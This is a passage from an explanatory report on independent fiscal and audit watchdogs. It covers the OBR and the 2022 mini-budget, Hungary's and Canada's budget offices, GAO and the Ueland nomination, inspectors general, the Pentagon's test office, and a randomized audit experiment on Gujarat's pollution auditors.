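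Lack of time was a poor excuse for bypassing the OBR. Hughes said it could work faster than its usual ten weeks in exceptional circumstances and had done so six times before, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury and OBR confirm emergency budget preparations began in July*.

The OBR told Kwarteng in a note that his plans could boost the economy but also add to borrowing, especially at first, Eastern Eye later reported. For ten months only the government, which the OBR was meant to check, had the note, and Parliament could not read it. The OBR published it in July 2023, when the Information Commissioner decided that exceptional public interest required its release, as Hughes (2023) explained to an MP.

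Investors sold gilts (British government bonds). When the price of a gilt falls, its yield rises and the government pays more to borrow. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave MPs a day-by-day account in a letter of 5 October. The table shows changes in long-term yields in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). From 26 September, the figures are for 30-year gilts.

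| Date | Event | Change in yield |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Bank of England's monetary policy decision | Up about 20 |
| 23 September | Mini-budget | Up 30 |
| 26 September | Pension fund managers warn of forced sales | Up about 50 |
| 27 September | Brief recovery in the morning | Down 20, then up 67 by evening |
| 28 September | Bank announces gilt purchases | Down more than 100 |

Before that week, the largest daily rise since 2000 had been 29 basis points, according to Cunliffe (2022).

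Pension funds had made the fall worse. Many invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy gilts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a pension fund that has £100 and puts £30 into an LDI fund. The LDI fund borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts lose 20% of their value, the holding is worth £120, the same as the debt, and the £30 is lost. The pension fund still has £70 and could top up the LDI fund, but its trustees may have to approve the transfer first. The LDI fund cannot wait, so it sells gilts, which lowers the price further and causes losses at other LDI funds.

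On 26 September, fund managers' warnings implied forced sales of at least £50 billion in a market that traded about £12 billion a day. By the next evening, several had told the Bank that their funds would probably have to start winding up in the morning. On 28 September, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts every weekday until 14 October. It needed to buy only £3.7 billion in the first six auctions.

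In a letter of 10 October (HM Treasury, *Growth Plan and OBR Forecast*, 2022), Kwarteng brought the promised OBR forecast forward from 23 November to 31 October. Truss dismissed him four days later. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed almost all the tax cuts on 17 October, and Truss announced her resignation that week. The OBR published its forecast on 17 November.

### How much the missing forecast mattered

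Pinter and colleagues compared gilts that LDI funds held in large amounts with gilts of similar maturity that they held in small amounts. They estimate that forced selling caused about half of the fall in prices and that fiscal policy probably caused the rest. The LDI funds were reacting to the initial fall, so to the extent that the missing forecast caused that fall, it also contributed to the forced selling.

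Nobody seems to have measured that share. Simon French, an economist at the investment bank Panmure Gordon, told the New Statesman (2022) that sidelining the OBR was one of several warning signs, along with hostile briefing against the Bank and the sacking of Tom Scholar, the Treasury's top official. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, said the unfunded tax cuts and the lack of an OBR assessment were together a powerful signal to sell, but thought Kwarteng's immediate promise of more tax cuts was a stronger one.

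Bond prices give some reason to doubt that investors had lost faith in British institutions. Ilzetzki (2024), in *UK Financial Crisis of 2022*, found that yields on inflation-protected gilts rose as much as yields on ordinary ones, so investors did not expect the government to inflate its debts away. He concludes that they expected the Bank to raise interest rates to offset a bad policy. That alone does not explain the fall in the pound, since higher expected interest rates usually strengthen a currency. The economics blog Mainly Macro, in *Why it is crucial to understand why financial markets move* (2022), attributes the fall to uncertainty, because Kwarteng had not explained how he would pay for the tax cuts and investors could not tell whether or when spending cuts would follow.

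An OBR forecast would have removed only some of this uncertainty. The OBR bases its forecasts on policies the government has announced, so it could have shown how large the gap was but not how Kwarteng would fill it. The official figure might have alarmed investors more. Markets calmed on 17 October, when Hunt withdrew the tax cuts, according to Oxford Economics' *More fiscal U-turns reassure UK markets, but at a price* (2022). The OBR had not yet published a forecast, although investors knew by then that one was coming. The tax cuts and the pension funds' borrowing probably explain more of the crisis than the missing forecast does.

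The forecast might have mattered more before the announcement. If Kwarteng had known that the OBR would publish its assessment within minutes of his speech, he might have cut taxes by less or paired the cuts with savings, but bond prices can't show whether he would have.

### The fiscal lock and the early release

The next government changed the law through the UK Parliament's *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, which requires the Treasury to ask for a forecast before a minister announces any "fiscally significant" measures to the Commons. If it doesn't, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish its own costing as soon as it reasonably can. The threshold is 1% of GDP in any financial year, or about £30 billion, according to the tax news site Regfollower, so the mini-budget would have exceeded it. Measures that respond to an emergency are exempt if they will end within two years.

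Under the act, a chancellor can still make the announcement but can no longer keep the OBR quiet afterwards. The Treasury also drafts the charter that sets the threshold, though it must publish proposed changes at least 28 days before laying them before Parliament.

The OBR caused its next crisis itself. On 26 November 2025, budget day, journalists found its forecast online before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had begun her speech. The BBC (2025) reported that they had guessed the web address from those of earlier reports. The first successful request came at 11:35, and Reuters was publishing details six minutes later, according to City AM's *Budget documents accessed thousands of times before release*. The OBR's first investigation found 43 early downloads. The Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had found at least 24,701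 and confirmed that the same fault exposed the March 2025 forecast.

Hughes resigned on 1 December. The Treasury, which recruits the chair, took more than six months to nominate a replacement, and MPs approved the economist Jonathan Haskel only in July 2026. The two remaining committee members ran the office in the meantime. The OBR now publishes its forecasts on the government's website, and the Treasury uploaded the March 2026 one on its behalf. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) states that no minister or official pressed the office to change any analysis. Still, the Treasury gained a practical role in releasing the forecasts that are meant to check it. The OBR's budget is frozen in cash terms for two years, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. Curtice and colleagues see the office's limited resources as part of the background to the error.

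A parliamentary inquiry followed. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (September 2026), the Treasury Committee rejected fundamental changes to the OBR's position or independence. It suspected that many calls for reform came from people who wanted more room to spend.

### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary's parliament created its Fiscal Council in late 2008, when the country was taking an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union. George Kopits, a former IMF economist, chaired the three-member council. Members had nine-year terms, which should have outlasted two elections. The council's staff made independent projections and estimated the cost of bills, much as CBO does.

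Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in April 2010. That autumn Hungary's Fiscal Council criticised the draft 2011 budget for its optimistic assumptions and lack of transparency. Within weeks the government moved to cut nearly all the council's funding. In December parliament ended the members' terms early and abolished the council's staff.

Hungary kept a body called the Fiscal Council, but without a comparable team of analysts. Its new members were the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the president. Hungary's new constitution, in force from 2012, then gave the council a veto over any budget that broke the country's debt rule. Few fiscal councils have so much formal power. But a council without analysts has to judge the budget largely from the government's own figures, so it may not know when to use its veto.

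The timing suggests retaliation, but Fidesz was weakening other checks too, so the council might have lost its staff even if it had praised the budget. In November 2010, the party restricted the constitutional court's power to review tax and budget laws after the court struck down a tax on severance pay.

### Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer

Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer, Kevin Page, took office in 2008 with much weaker protection. The cabinet could dismiss him at will, and his office was part of the Library of Parliament, which controlled his budget. He published an estimate of the cost of the war in Afghanistan during that year's election campaign, and the library later temporarily withheld about a third of his planned funding.

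Page's best-known dispute was over the F-35 fighter. In March 2011 he estimated that 65 of the aircraft would cost about US$29 billion to buy and run over thirty years, roughly twice the government's figure. Ministers dismissed his estimate. A year later the auditor general reported that the defence department had held an internal estimate of C$25 billion since 2010. Page's estimate was much closer to that figure than anything the department had told Parliament.

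In 2012 the government announced cuts of about C$5 billion a year, and Page asked departments what they would cut. Many refused to tell him, so he went to the Federal Court. In April 2013, a month after Page's term ended, the judge dismissed the case because the question was still hypothetical, but rejected the argument that courts could play no part in such disputes.

A 2017 law made the office independent of the library. Both houses must now approve the officer, who serves for seven years, and the government can remove the officer only for cause and at the request of both houses. The law also gives the officer free and timely access to departments' information, with exceptions such as cabinet secrets. If a department refuses a request, the officer can report it to the Speakers or to a committee, so enforcement still depends on whether Parliament chooses to act.

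Departments can also share information on terms that make it useless to Parliament. In June 2024 Yves Giroux, the second budget officer after Page, told MPs that the government had given him its own analysis of the carbon tax on condition that he did not publish it. Ministers released the figures about a week later.

Giroux's term ended in September 2025 without a permanent successor. The cabinet can fill a vacancy for up to six months without Parliament's approval, and it appointed Jason Jacques, an official from the office. Jacques told MPs that federal finances were on an unsustainable path and forecast a deficit of C$68.5 billion for 2025–26. The November budget put it at C$78.3 billion. His interim term expired in early March 2026. Parliament therefore has the least say over appointments when a government leaves the post vacant, although in this case the interim officer still warned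 openly about federal finances.

### Do fiscal councils make forecasts less optimistic?

Eurozone countries agreed to keep deficits below 3% of GDP, which gives a government above that limit a reason to forecast a quick improvement. In their 2013 paper *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that governments above the limit systematically forecast improvements that did not happen. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution supplied budget forecasts. In 2019, Roel Beetsma and colleagues used IMF data on fiscal councils and found what they called tentative evidence that countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and kept to their fiscal rules more often.

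Curtice and colleagues cite more recent studies, including IMF work from 2025, in which effective fiscal rules with an independent monitor reduce government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. They calculate that this would save Britain £37–55 billion a year. That seems to credit the OBR with too much, because the estimate covers the rules and the monitor together, and the calculation applies the saving to the whole national debt, much of which the government borrowed years ago at fixed rates.

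All these comparisons may overstate the councils' effect, because careful governments may be the ones that create councils, and they would probably have made sober forecasts anyway. Hungary suggests a second bias. If governments that resent scrutiny close their councils, the councils that remain in later data will tend to be in countries whose governments were already willing to listen.

European law partly gets around the first problem. Since 2013, eurozone governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts produced or endorsed by an independent body, so some countries acquired a council that their politicians might not have chosen to create. But the European Commission tightened its own supervision of budgets at the same time, so it is hard to separate the councils' effect from the Commission's.

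Independent forecasters can also be too optimistic because of bad luck or bad models. In its 2025 review of its own record, the OBR found that it had tended to overestimate growth in the years up to 2023–24 and underestimate inflation, and so had badly underestimated government borrowing.

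## Government auditors and inspectors general

Budget offices estimate what a government will spend. Auditors check afterwards what it did with the money, and they need the departments' own records to do so. An external auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), works for the legislature. An internal watchdog, such as a US inspector general, works inside the department it examines and reports to both the department's head and Congress. Internal watchdogs usually see more than external auditors, but the government can punish them more easily.

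The second Trump administration has put pressure on both kinds. It dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, halved the staff of the Pentagon's testing office that May, and in November 2026 nominated one of its own budget officials to run GAO.

### GAO's powers and protections

Until 1921, Treasury officials audited the federal government's accounts. The Budget and Accounting Act of that year gave the work to GAO, which answers to Congress. GAO now has about 3,000 employees, who audit accounts, evaluate programmes and issue legal decisions on whether agencies have obeyed spending laws. In November 2026 it reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit. A senator quoted in *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026) said the building turned out to be unsuitable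 for the detention centre the department wanted.

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term and so doesn't need a president's favor to be reappointed. The president nominates the comptroller general and the Senate confirms the choice, but the president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, as Goldsmith (2026) explains in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?* Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution on listed grounds such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so a president could obstruct the removal of a compliant comptroller general.

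Congress's power to remove the comptroller general, who heads GAO, also limits what GAO can do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, and it struck down a procedure that let the comptroller general determine automatic spending cuts. GAO can investigate, advise and publish, but it cannot order an agency to change anything.

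A 1980 law gives Congress a say in the nomination too. When the post falls vacant, ten legislators form a commission. They are the Speaker, the Senate's president pro tempore, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of one oversight committee in each chamber. According to GAO's *Comptroller General*, a page on the office's history, the commission must recommend at least three people, and the president may ask for more names before choosing one of those recommended. The statute provides only for recommendations, so it is less clear that the president must choose from the list.

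*Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes the three times the commission has completed the process. In 1981 the members voted for eight candidates, and Ronald Reagan nominated one of them, Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the members could not agree, so each party sent Bill Clinton its own list. Clinton nominated David Walker, who was on both parties' lists and Clinton's own. After Walker resigned in 2008, the commission interviewed about 20 people over two years but again could not agree. Barack Obama received two lists and chose Gene Dodaro.

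Appointing a comptroller general can be slow, and the Senate confirmed Walker more than two years after Bowsher left. But a vacancy at GAO does not let the president choose the stand-in, as a vacancy at the budget office lets a Canadian cabinet do. The general law on filling vacant federal posts does not apply to GAO, as the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington notes in *The changing of GAO’s guard*. A departing comptroller general can name the stand-in, as Walker did with Dodaro.

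### Walker v. Cheney

GAO has a broad legal right to agencies' records. If an agency does not produce them within a reasonable time, the comptroller general can send a written demand, wait 20 days for a reply, report the refusal to the president and Congress, and after another 20 days sue in federal court. The law excludes some intelligence records. The president or the director of OMB can also block a suit over internal deliberations or law-enforcement files by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

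In 2001 two Democratic congressmen, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to find out whom a White House task force on energy policy had consulted. Vice President Dick Cheney, who led the task force, refused to supply the names. GAO dropped its request for minutes and notes but still wanted to know who had attended the meetings, when, and on what subjects. In February 2002 David Walker, the head of GAO, sued. It was the first time GAO had sued the executive branch over access to records.

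John Bates, a federal district judge, dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December without deciding whether GAO had a right to the information. Anyone who sues in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. Bates held that Walker had no personal stake in the records and that Congress's general interest in them was too vague to count, particularly because neither chamber nor any committee had issued a subpoena or authorised the suit. Walker did not appeal.

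One district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and in 2017 Congress amended the records law to mention lawsuits expressly. The amendment strengthens GAO's position, but a statute cannot waive the constitutional requirement of an injury, so an agency could raise the same defence again. The ruling's reasoning also makes GAO's access depend on politics, because GAO is most likely to get disputed records when a committee majority will back it with a subpoena, and majorities are least willing to do that when their own party holds the White House.

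### The Mexico Declaration

Most countries have a national auditor, and nearly all belong to the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions. Its members agreed on eight principles of independence in the Mexico Declaration of 2007. The declaration has no legal force, but it lists protections more fully than any one country's statute. The table compares the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) with the declaration's principles.

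| Principle | GAO's position |
|---|---|
| A legal framework that works in practice | Met by the 1921 act and later statutes |
| Independent heads with secure tenure and legal immunity | Long term, and no dismissal by the president, but the president nominates |
| A broad mandate and full discretion | Broad mandate, though most of the work starts with a request or instruction from Congress |
| Unrestricted access to information | Broad right with exceptions, and doubtful enforcement in court |
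| The right and duty to report | Met |
| Freedom over the content, timing and publication of reports | Mostly met; a legislator who requested a report can delay its release by up to 30 days |
| Effective follow-up on recommendations | GAO publishes the status of each recommendation but cannot compel agencies to act |
| Financial and managerial autonomy, and enough resources | Congress sets the budget each year |

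The declaration asks for an appointment process that keeps the head independent of the executive. In the United States the president nominates the auditor of the president's own administration, and the commission is the main safeguard against abuse of that power. CBO avoids this problem because Congress appoints its director. Since Donald Trump fired the librarian of Congress in 2025, legislators have considered moving other agencies closer to that arrangement. In March 2026 they cancelled a committee vote on one such bill so they could seek bipartisan agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Weigh Changing GAO, Librarian of Congress Appointments* (2026).

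### GAO's findings on withheld funds

The appointment matters more than usual because GAO and the White House are in open conflict over withheld money. The Impoundment Control Act, part of the 1974 budget law, requires a president who wants to cancel spending to ask Congress. The president may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request.

Suppose Congress gives the government until 30 September to commit $100 million for clinics. If the president asks Congress in March to cancel the money, the government can withhold it for 45 days, but must release it in the spring if Congress does nothing. If the president asks in late August, the 45 days run past 30 September and the money expires without Congress voting to cancel it. GAO holds that the Impoundment Control Act does not allow this tactic, known as a pocket rescission.

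In September 2026 GAO found that a pocket rescission of $810 million was illegal, as Krawzak (2026) reports in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*. It had already found several other violations since Trump returned to office. OMB director Russell Vought replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan", and the administration argues that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive.

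On paper, GAO can do more than publish a finding, because the act lets the comptroller general sue to have withheld money released. CREW's *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office* describes the comptroller general as the only official with that power. The power became more important in September 2025, when the Supreme Court issued an interim order letting the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid, partly because the act probably prevents aid groups from bringing such cases themselves.

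Comptrollers general have used their power to sue over money that the government withholds only once. Elmer Staats sued in 1975 over housing funds, and the government released the money before the court decided the case. Dodaro, whose term ended in December 2025, never sued the Trump administration. That month the law professor David Super told Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, that he no longer thought Dodaro's departure mattered so much, because GAO had done so little. A suit might have met the objection that defeated Walker, though GAO would have had a better answer because the act authorises suits over specific sums that Congress had voted. Nobody knows whether a court would have accepted that answer.

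House Republicans tried to weaken GAO through its budget. In June 2025 the appropriations committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that gave GAO $415.4 million, a cut of nearly half, according to Exchange Monitor's *Wrap Up* (2025). Section 121 of the bill would also have stopped GAO from enforcing the Impoundment Control Act, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Fiscal Year 2026 Legislative Branch Full Committee Markup Roll Call Votes*. Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026) describes the restriction more narrowly, as a ban on suing without Congress's approval.

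The National Taxpayers Union's *Comptroller General Dodaro’s Final Testimony Underscores Why Congress Needs a Strong Watchdog* records that neither change became law and that the final measure preserved GAO's funding. But Orice Williams Brown, the acting comptroller general, told senators in April 2026 that GAO would have to keep reducing its workforce even if it received the $860 million it wanted for 2027, a 5.9% increase.

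### The Ueland nomination

On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland as comptroller general. Ueland had been OMB's deputy director for management since 2025, and before that was Vought's acting chief of staff. Vought has said that GAO should not exist. Democrats had just won control of Congress starting in January, so Republicans had about six weeks to confirm Ueland on their own.

The commission never met. Krawzak reports that on 11 November, Republican staff of the Senate's homeland security committee asked some Democratic offices to suggest names by 8 a.m. the next day. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, then announced a hearing for a nominee he did not name. When Democrats protested, Paul answered that they had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had submitted separate lists the last time. A few days later, Dodaro, Walker and the economist Steve Hanke wrote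 in *Fortune* that the law requires the commission to send the president at least three names.

Paul is right about the separate lists, but they followed joint interviews and long deliberation, and produced a nominee both parties could accept. Unlike an overnight request for names, the commission let the minority see the candidates early and object before the president had committed to anyone.

Ueland's supporters can argue that he knows Congress well, having worked in the Senate for at least fifteen years, including as Republican staff director of its budget committee. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who opposes the nomination, calls him nominally qualified and says that some Republican senators consider GAO biased towards Democrats, and that others may sincerely believe the Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional.

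Some conservatives also want GAO to spend more effort on waste. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* urged Republicans to fill the post while they could, because no Republican president had nominated a comptroller general since Reagan. Debt Dispatch's *A Strong GAO is Essential to Fiscal Responsibility* discusses a reform plan that would end GAO's role in enforcing the act, to spare it needless political conflict, and counters that an auditor doing its job cannot avoid some conflict. Paul complained that waste and fraud had grown under Dodaro, though he blamed Congress for ignoring GAO's recommendations. If Congress is to blame, a different comptroller general would not solve the problem.

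At his hearing on 19 November, Ueland said he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey" of the White House. He also said he was not there as a plant and had hardly discussed the job with Vought, according to Heckman and Newhouse's *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* (2026). John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, had worried that the nomination was too partisan, but Ueland's assurances persuaded him, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026).

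Ueland's promise is hard to trust. Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for trusting an informant include a penalty for lying and a visible sacrifice, and his promise involves neither. He could break it once in office and still serve until 2041, because Congress could remove him only on the listed grounds and would probably have to override a veto. The rules that protect an independent auditor from the president would also make it hard for Congress to remove an auditor the president controls. Ueland's record is another reason for doubt, since he supported Trump's position on "restoring impoundment authority" in written answers to the Senate in 2025.

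Goldsmith writes that a comptroller general could help the executive by declining to sue, shaping GAO's legal decisions on withheld money, giving congressional committees less help, and choosing which investigations get staff. Dodaro did not sue either, so for now the last three probably matter more. They would also be harder to detect, because Congress would not know which investigations GAO had never started.

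Even a comptroller general who kept the promise could damage GAO. In an open letter, 540 former employees argued that once one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, that party can easily dismiss even the strongest evidence. Some Republicans already see the current GAO as partisan, so a bipartisan appointment would not solve the problem, but Ueland's appointment would probably spread that view to Democrats.

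The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. By then Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, was refusing to let leaders include Ueland in a group of nominees that the Senate would confirm with a single vote, and they dropped him. Tillis said he objected to the process, not to Ueland, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). But he had earlier told reporters he was "not a fan", and he also worried that Ueland would be the only official who could sue OMB on Congress's behalf.

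On 4 December Tillis again refused to speed up the nomination, so Republicans would have to spend some of their few remaining days on a separate vote (Raw Story, *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush*, 2026). If they do not hold that vote, Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for someone both parties can support. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has committed his party to a bipartisan process (Heckman, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, 2026). So far, the shortage of Senate time and one senator's stubbornness have contributed more to the delay than the commission has.

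### Inspectors general

An inspector general has a weaker legal position than GAO but can see much more of what happens inside the agency. Congress created the modern system with the Inspector General Act of 1978, and more than 70 federal bodies now have an inspector general. The president appoints those in the large departments with the Senate's consent, and must by law choose them for integrity and professional skill, without regard to party. The heads of many smaller agencies appoint their own.

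The inspector general works under the general supervision of the department's head, who normally cannot stop an audit or investigation. In a few departments, including Defense and Justice, the head can do so for reasons such as national security, but Congress must receive an explanation.

Twice a year the inspector general writes a report on the office's findings. The agency head has 30 days to send it to Congress and may attach comments but not change the text. If a problem is particularly serious, the inspector general can write to the agency head at once, and the head must forward the letter to Congress within seven days. The law also requires inspectors general to keep both the agency head and Congress fully informed between reports.

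This dual reporting can help both the secretary and Congress. A secretary in charge of 100,000 people depends on subordinates for information, much as Congress depends on the secretary, and may want to know if a regional office is falsifying its invoices. The two roles conflict when the evidence concerns the secretary or the White House. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, received a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but Atkinson told the intelligence committees that it existed. The House impeached Trump over the matter that December, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

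Inspectors general have stronger rights to records than GAO or CBO. After the FBI had refused for years to hand over certain files until its lawyers had reviewed them, Congress passed a law in 2016 that gives inspectors general access to all of their agency's records unless a statute expressly excludes them. They can also subpoena documents from contractors. Because their staff work alongside the agency's employees, those employees know where to take a complaint.

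The weak point of inspectors general is that the president can dismiss them. A 2008 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. In 2022, after Trump had removed several inspectors general in his first term, Congress began requiring a detailed rationale specific to each case. On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House dismissed about 17 by email, effective immediately and without prior notice to Congress. The emails cited changing priorities.

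Reagan set a partial precedent in 1981, when he dismissed every inspector general on taking office and later rehired some of them, but the notice period did not exist then. A new president can reasonably want senior officials he trusts, but that is a weaker reason to replace inspectors general, because their job is to report on his appointees. Congress wrote the notice rule to slow such dismissals.

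Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law but did not reinstate them. She reasoned that missing 30 days of work was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies reinstatement, and that Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after giving notice. She did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional.

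The ruling makes the protection look weak. The 30-day wait was supposed to give Congress time to question a dismissal before it took effect. A president who skips it loses in court eight months later, but the dismissed inspector general stays out of office. Congress had other ways to respond, such as refusing to confirm replacements, but the Senate majority did not use them.

Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development, kept his job through the January dismissals. On 10 February 2025 his office warned that staff cuts and a freeze on aid had left the agency largely unable to monitor $8.2 billion of unspent humanitarian funds. The White House dismissed him the next day without giving a reason, but the timing strongly suggests retaliation.

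The choice of successors raises the same concern as Ueland's nomination. To replace the dismissed inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, Trump chose Cheryl Mason, an adviser to the department's secretary, and the Senate confirmed her in 2025. Mason had long experience of the department as chair of its appeals board, but she would be investigating people she had recently worked with.

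The administration also has some control over funding. Congress votes the funds, but OMB releases them in instalments. In autumn 2025 OMB withheld funding from the council that trains inspectors general, investigates complaints against them and hosts many of their websites. Some of the sites went offline, so the public could not use them to read old reports or submit tips. OMB released part of the money after two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected.

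### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does a narrower, more technical job. The army, navy and air force test their own weapons, and officers who have spent years on a programme have reason to want it to pass. Congress created the director's independent office in 1983 to approve the services' test plans, watch the tests and judge whether each weapon works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions.

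The president appoints the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation with the Senate's consent, and may remove the director but must tell Congress why. The director reports directly to the defence secretary and sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress, to which the secretary may add comments. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has given the secretary and Congress a judgement on its tests.

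Under this rule, the Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter only in March 2024, after the aircraft had finished long-delayed trials in a simulator and the director had reported on them. But the rule allows limited production before that approval, and the manufacturer had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. The director's office had publicly criticized the aircraft's reliability and software for years, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying a large fleet in the meantime.

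In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and cut back its contractors. His memo said an internal review had found redundant work the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The services run their own tests, so some duplication was likely, and slow testing can delay equipment that troops need. CNN reported another possible motive, citing unnamed sources who connected the decision to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile defence system.

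The duplication was part of the purpose. Congress wanted a second set of people to look at the same tests because it did not fully trust the first. The law still requires the director to report on every major weapon and the office to have enough professional staff, but it does not set a number. With half the people, the director can cover fewer programmes or rely more on the services' own analysis. Either change would be hard for Congress to notice because it would still receive the annual report.

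### The administration's hold on each watchdog

| | GAO | Inspectors general in large departments | Pentagon's test office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of head | President, after a commission's advice and with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent |
| Removal of head | Congress only | President, after 30 days' notice to Congress | President, who must give Congress reasons |
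| Staff and money | Congress | Congress votes the money and OMB releases it | Congress votes the money and the defence secretary sets staffing |
| Pressure since 2025 | Nomination of an OMB official | About 17 dismissals, and money withheld from their council | Staff cut from 94 to 46 |

The administration used a different method against each body, depending on how the law protected each one. It could not dismiss a comptroller general, so it waited for the term to end. It could dismiss inspectors general, but faced a lawsuit for doing so. It did not need to replace anyone at the test office, because the defence secretary controlled the number of staff.

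Dismissal is the quickest of these methods but also the most visible. It may not change an office's work straight away, because career deputies can continue audits already under way, though it may make them more cautious. An appointment takes longer and needs Senate confirmation, but it lets the new head choose what the office investigates, for 15 years in GAO's case. Staff cuts attract less attention than either and leave every legal duty in place. Their effects can also outlast the administration that made them, because finding and training people who understand how to test a missile defence system takes years, even if a later secretary restores the posts in a day.

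## What field experiments show about audits and auditors' pay

When a government weakens its auditor, it is hard to tell how much good the auditor was doing, because nobody can observe the same departments in the same years with and without one. Field experiments get round this by choosing at random which factories, villages or towns get a new kind of audit (the treatment group) and which carry on as before (the control group). Because the groups are chosen by chance, the audits are the likely cause if the groups later behave differently.

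### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative of these experiments took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm. A team from the firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the board.

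Auditors in the scheme needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But they still depended on the plants for work, and their low prices suggested that they were not doing thorough audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for $200 to $300. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a quick look. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

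With the board's cooperation, the researchers ran an experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
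3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary. If the auditor's reading was 100 units, the re-check reading was 200 and the standard deviation was 200, the score would be −0.5. They then averaged the scores across pollutants.

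Near the end of the second year, they also re-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% were in that band and 59% were over the limit. More plants also had very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently written down a passing figure without measuring, even where the true figure would have made the plant look better.

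The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, across all pollutants.

| | According to re-checks | According to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the particulate limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the reformed group than at one under the old system, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms.

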